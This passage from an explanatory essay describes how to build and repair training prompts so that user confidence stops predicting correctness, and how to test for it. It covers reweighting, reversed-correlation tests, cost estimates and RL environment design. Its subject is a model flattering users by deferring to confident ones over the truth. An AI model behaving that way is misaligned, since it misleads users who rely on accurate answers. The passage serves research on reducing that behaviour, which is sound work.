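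She can repair the table by reweighting. To count the four cells equally, she gives each true, confident prompt a weight of 0.83 and each true, hesitant prompt a weight of 1.25. For estimating an average, the weighted set is worth about 980 equally weighted prompts, so reweighting loses almost no precision. The same repair on the original, unbalanced prompts would give the 100 conflict prompts a weight of 5 and leave a set worth only 360. A large model could also memorise those heavily weighted prompts, as it can repeated examples. Reweighting therefore suits small leaks, and for larger ones she should rewrite the faulty prompts. Either repair can disturb other features, so she has to recompute the table afterwards.

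The 50 reserved topics supply 200 test prompts, and the 100 conflict prompts among them form the reversed-correlation test. Balanced training data has no correlation to reverse, so the test reverses the one in the original data, where confident users were usually right. A model that still defers to confident users will do worse on these prompts than on the other 100, and one that has learned to distrust confident users will do better. An accuracy of 80% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 points. Counting how often the answer changes between the confident and hesitant versions of the same claim measures reliance on confidence more directly. A second test uses the four reserved combinations of features to check whether the result holds for wordings absent from training.

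### Evidence, analogy and cost

The support for this procedure varies by part. Crossing makes tone useless as a predictor by simple arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues' trial with random user opinions suggests that training on such prompts works. Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting in experiments, but they used it to measure reward models, not to write training data. Checking the achieved levels is borrowed by analogy from survey research and steering experiments, where the aim is to estimate an effect. Using TCARD to choose wordings is also an analogy. None of these studies trained a model on prompts built, labelled and repaired in this way, so nobody knows how small the remaining correlations need to be.

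Checking prompts is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, about an eighth of a cent per rewrite at 2024 prices. If a label costs the same, two rewrites and 16 labels for each of 1,000 prompts would cost just over $20. The developer can therefore afford to generate more prompts than needed and discard those that fail.

Human work costs far more than a model's. Paying a crowdworker to revise a film review for Kaushik and colleagues cost about 500 times as much as a rewrite by GPT-4o. A developer who depends on people's judgements should let a model check the texts first, choose the comparisons with an optimal design, and have people relabel only a sample of what the model labelled.

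A developer building reinforcement-learning environments has to choose the combinations of features before she builds anything, because correlations are hard to repair afterwards. If each simulated software project takes days to build, discarding a tenth of them is too wasteful, and reweighting a few dozen gives some of them too much influence. She also has to build each environment so that she can switch the intended feature on and off. She can then run both versions and confirm that the switch changes the right behaviour and leaves the file names, task length and available tools unchanged.
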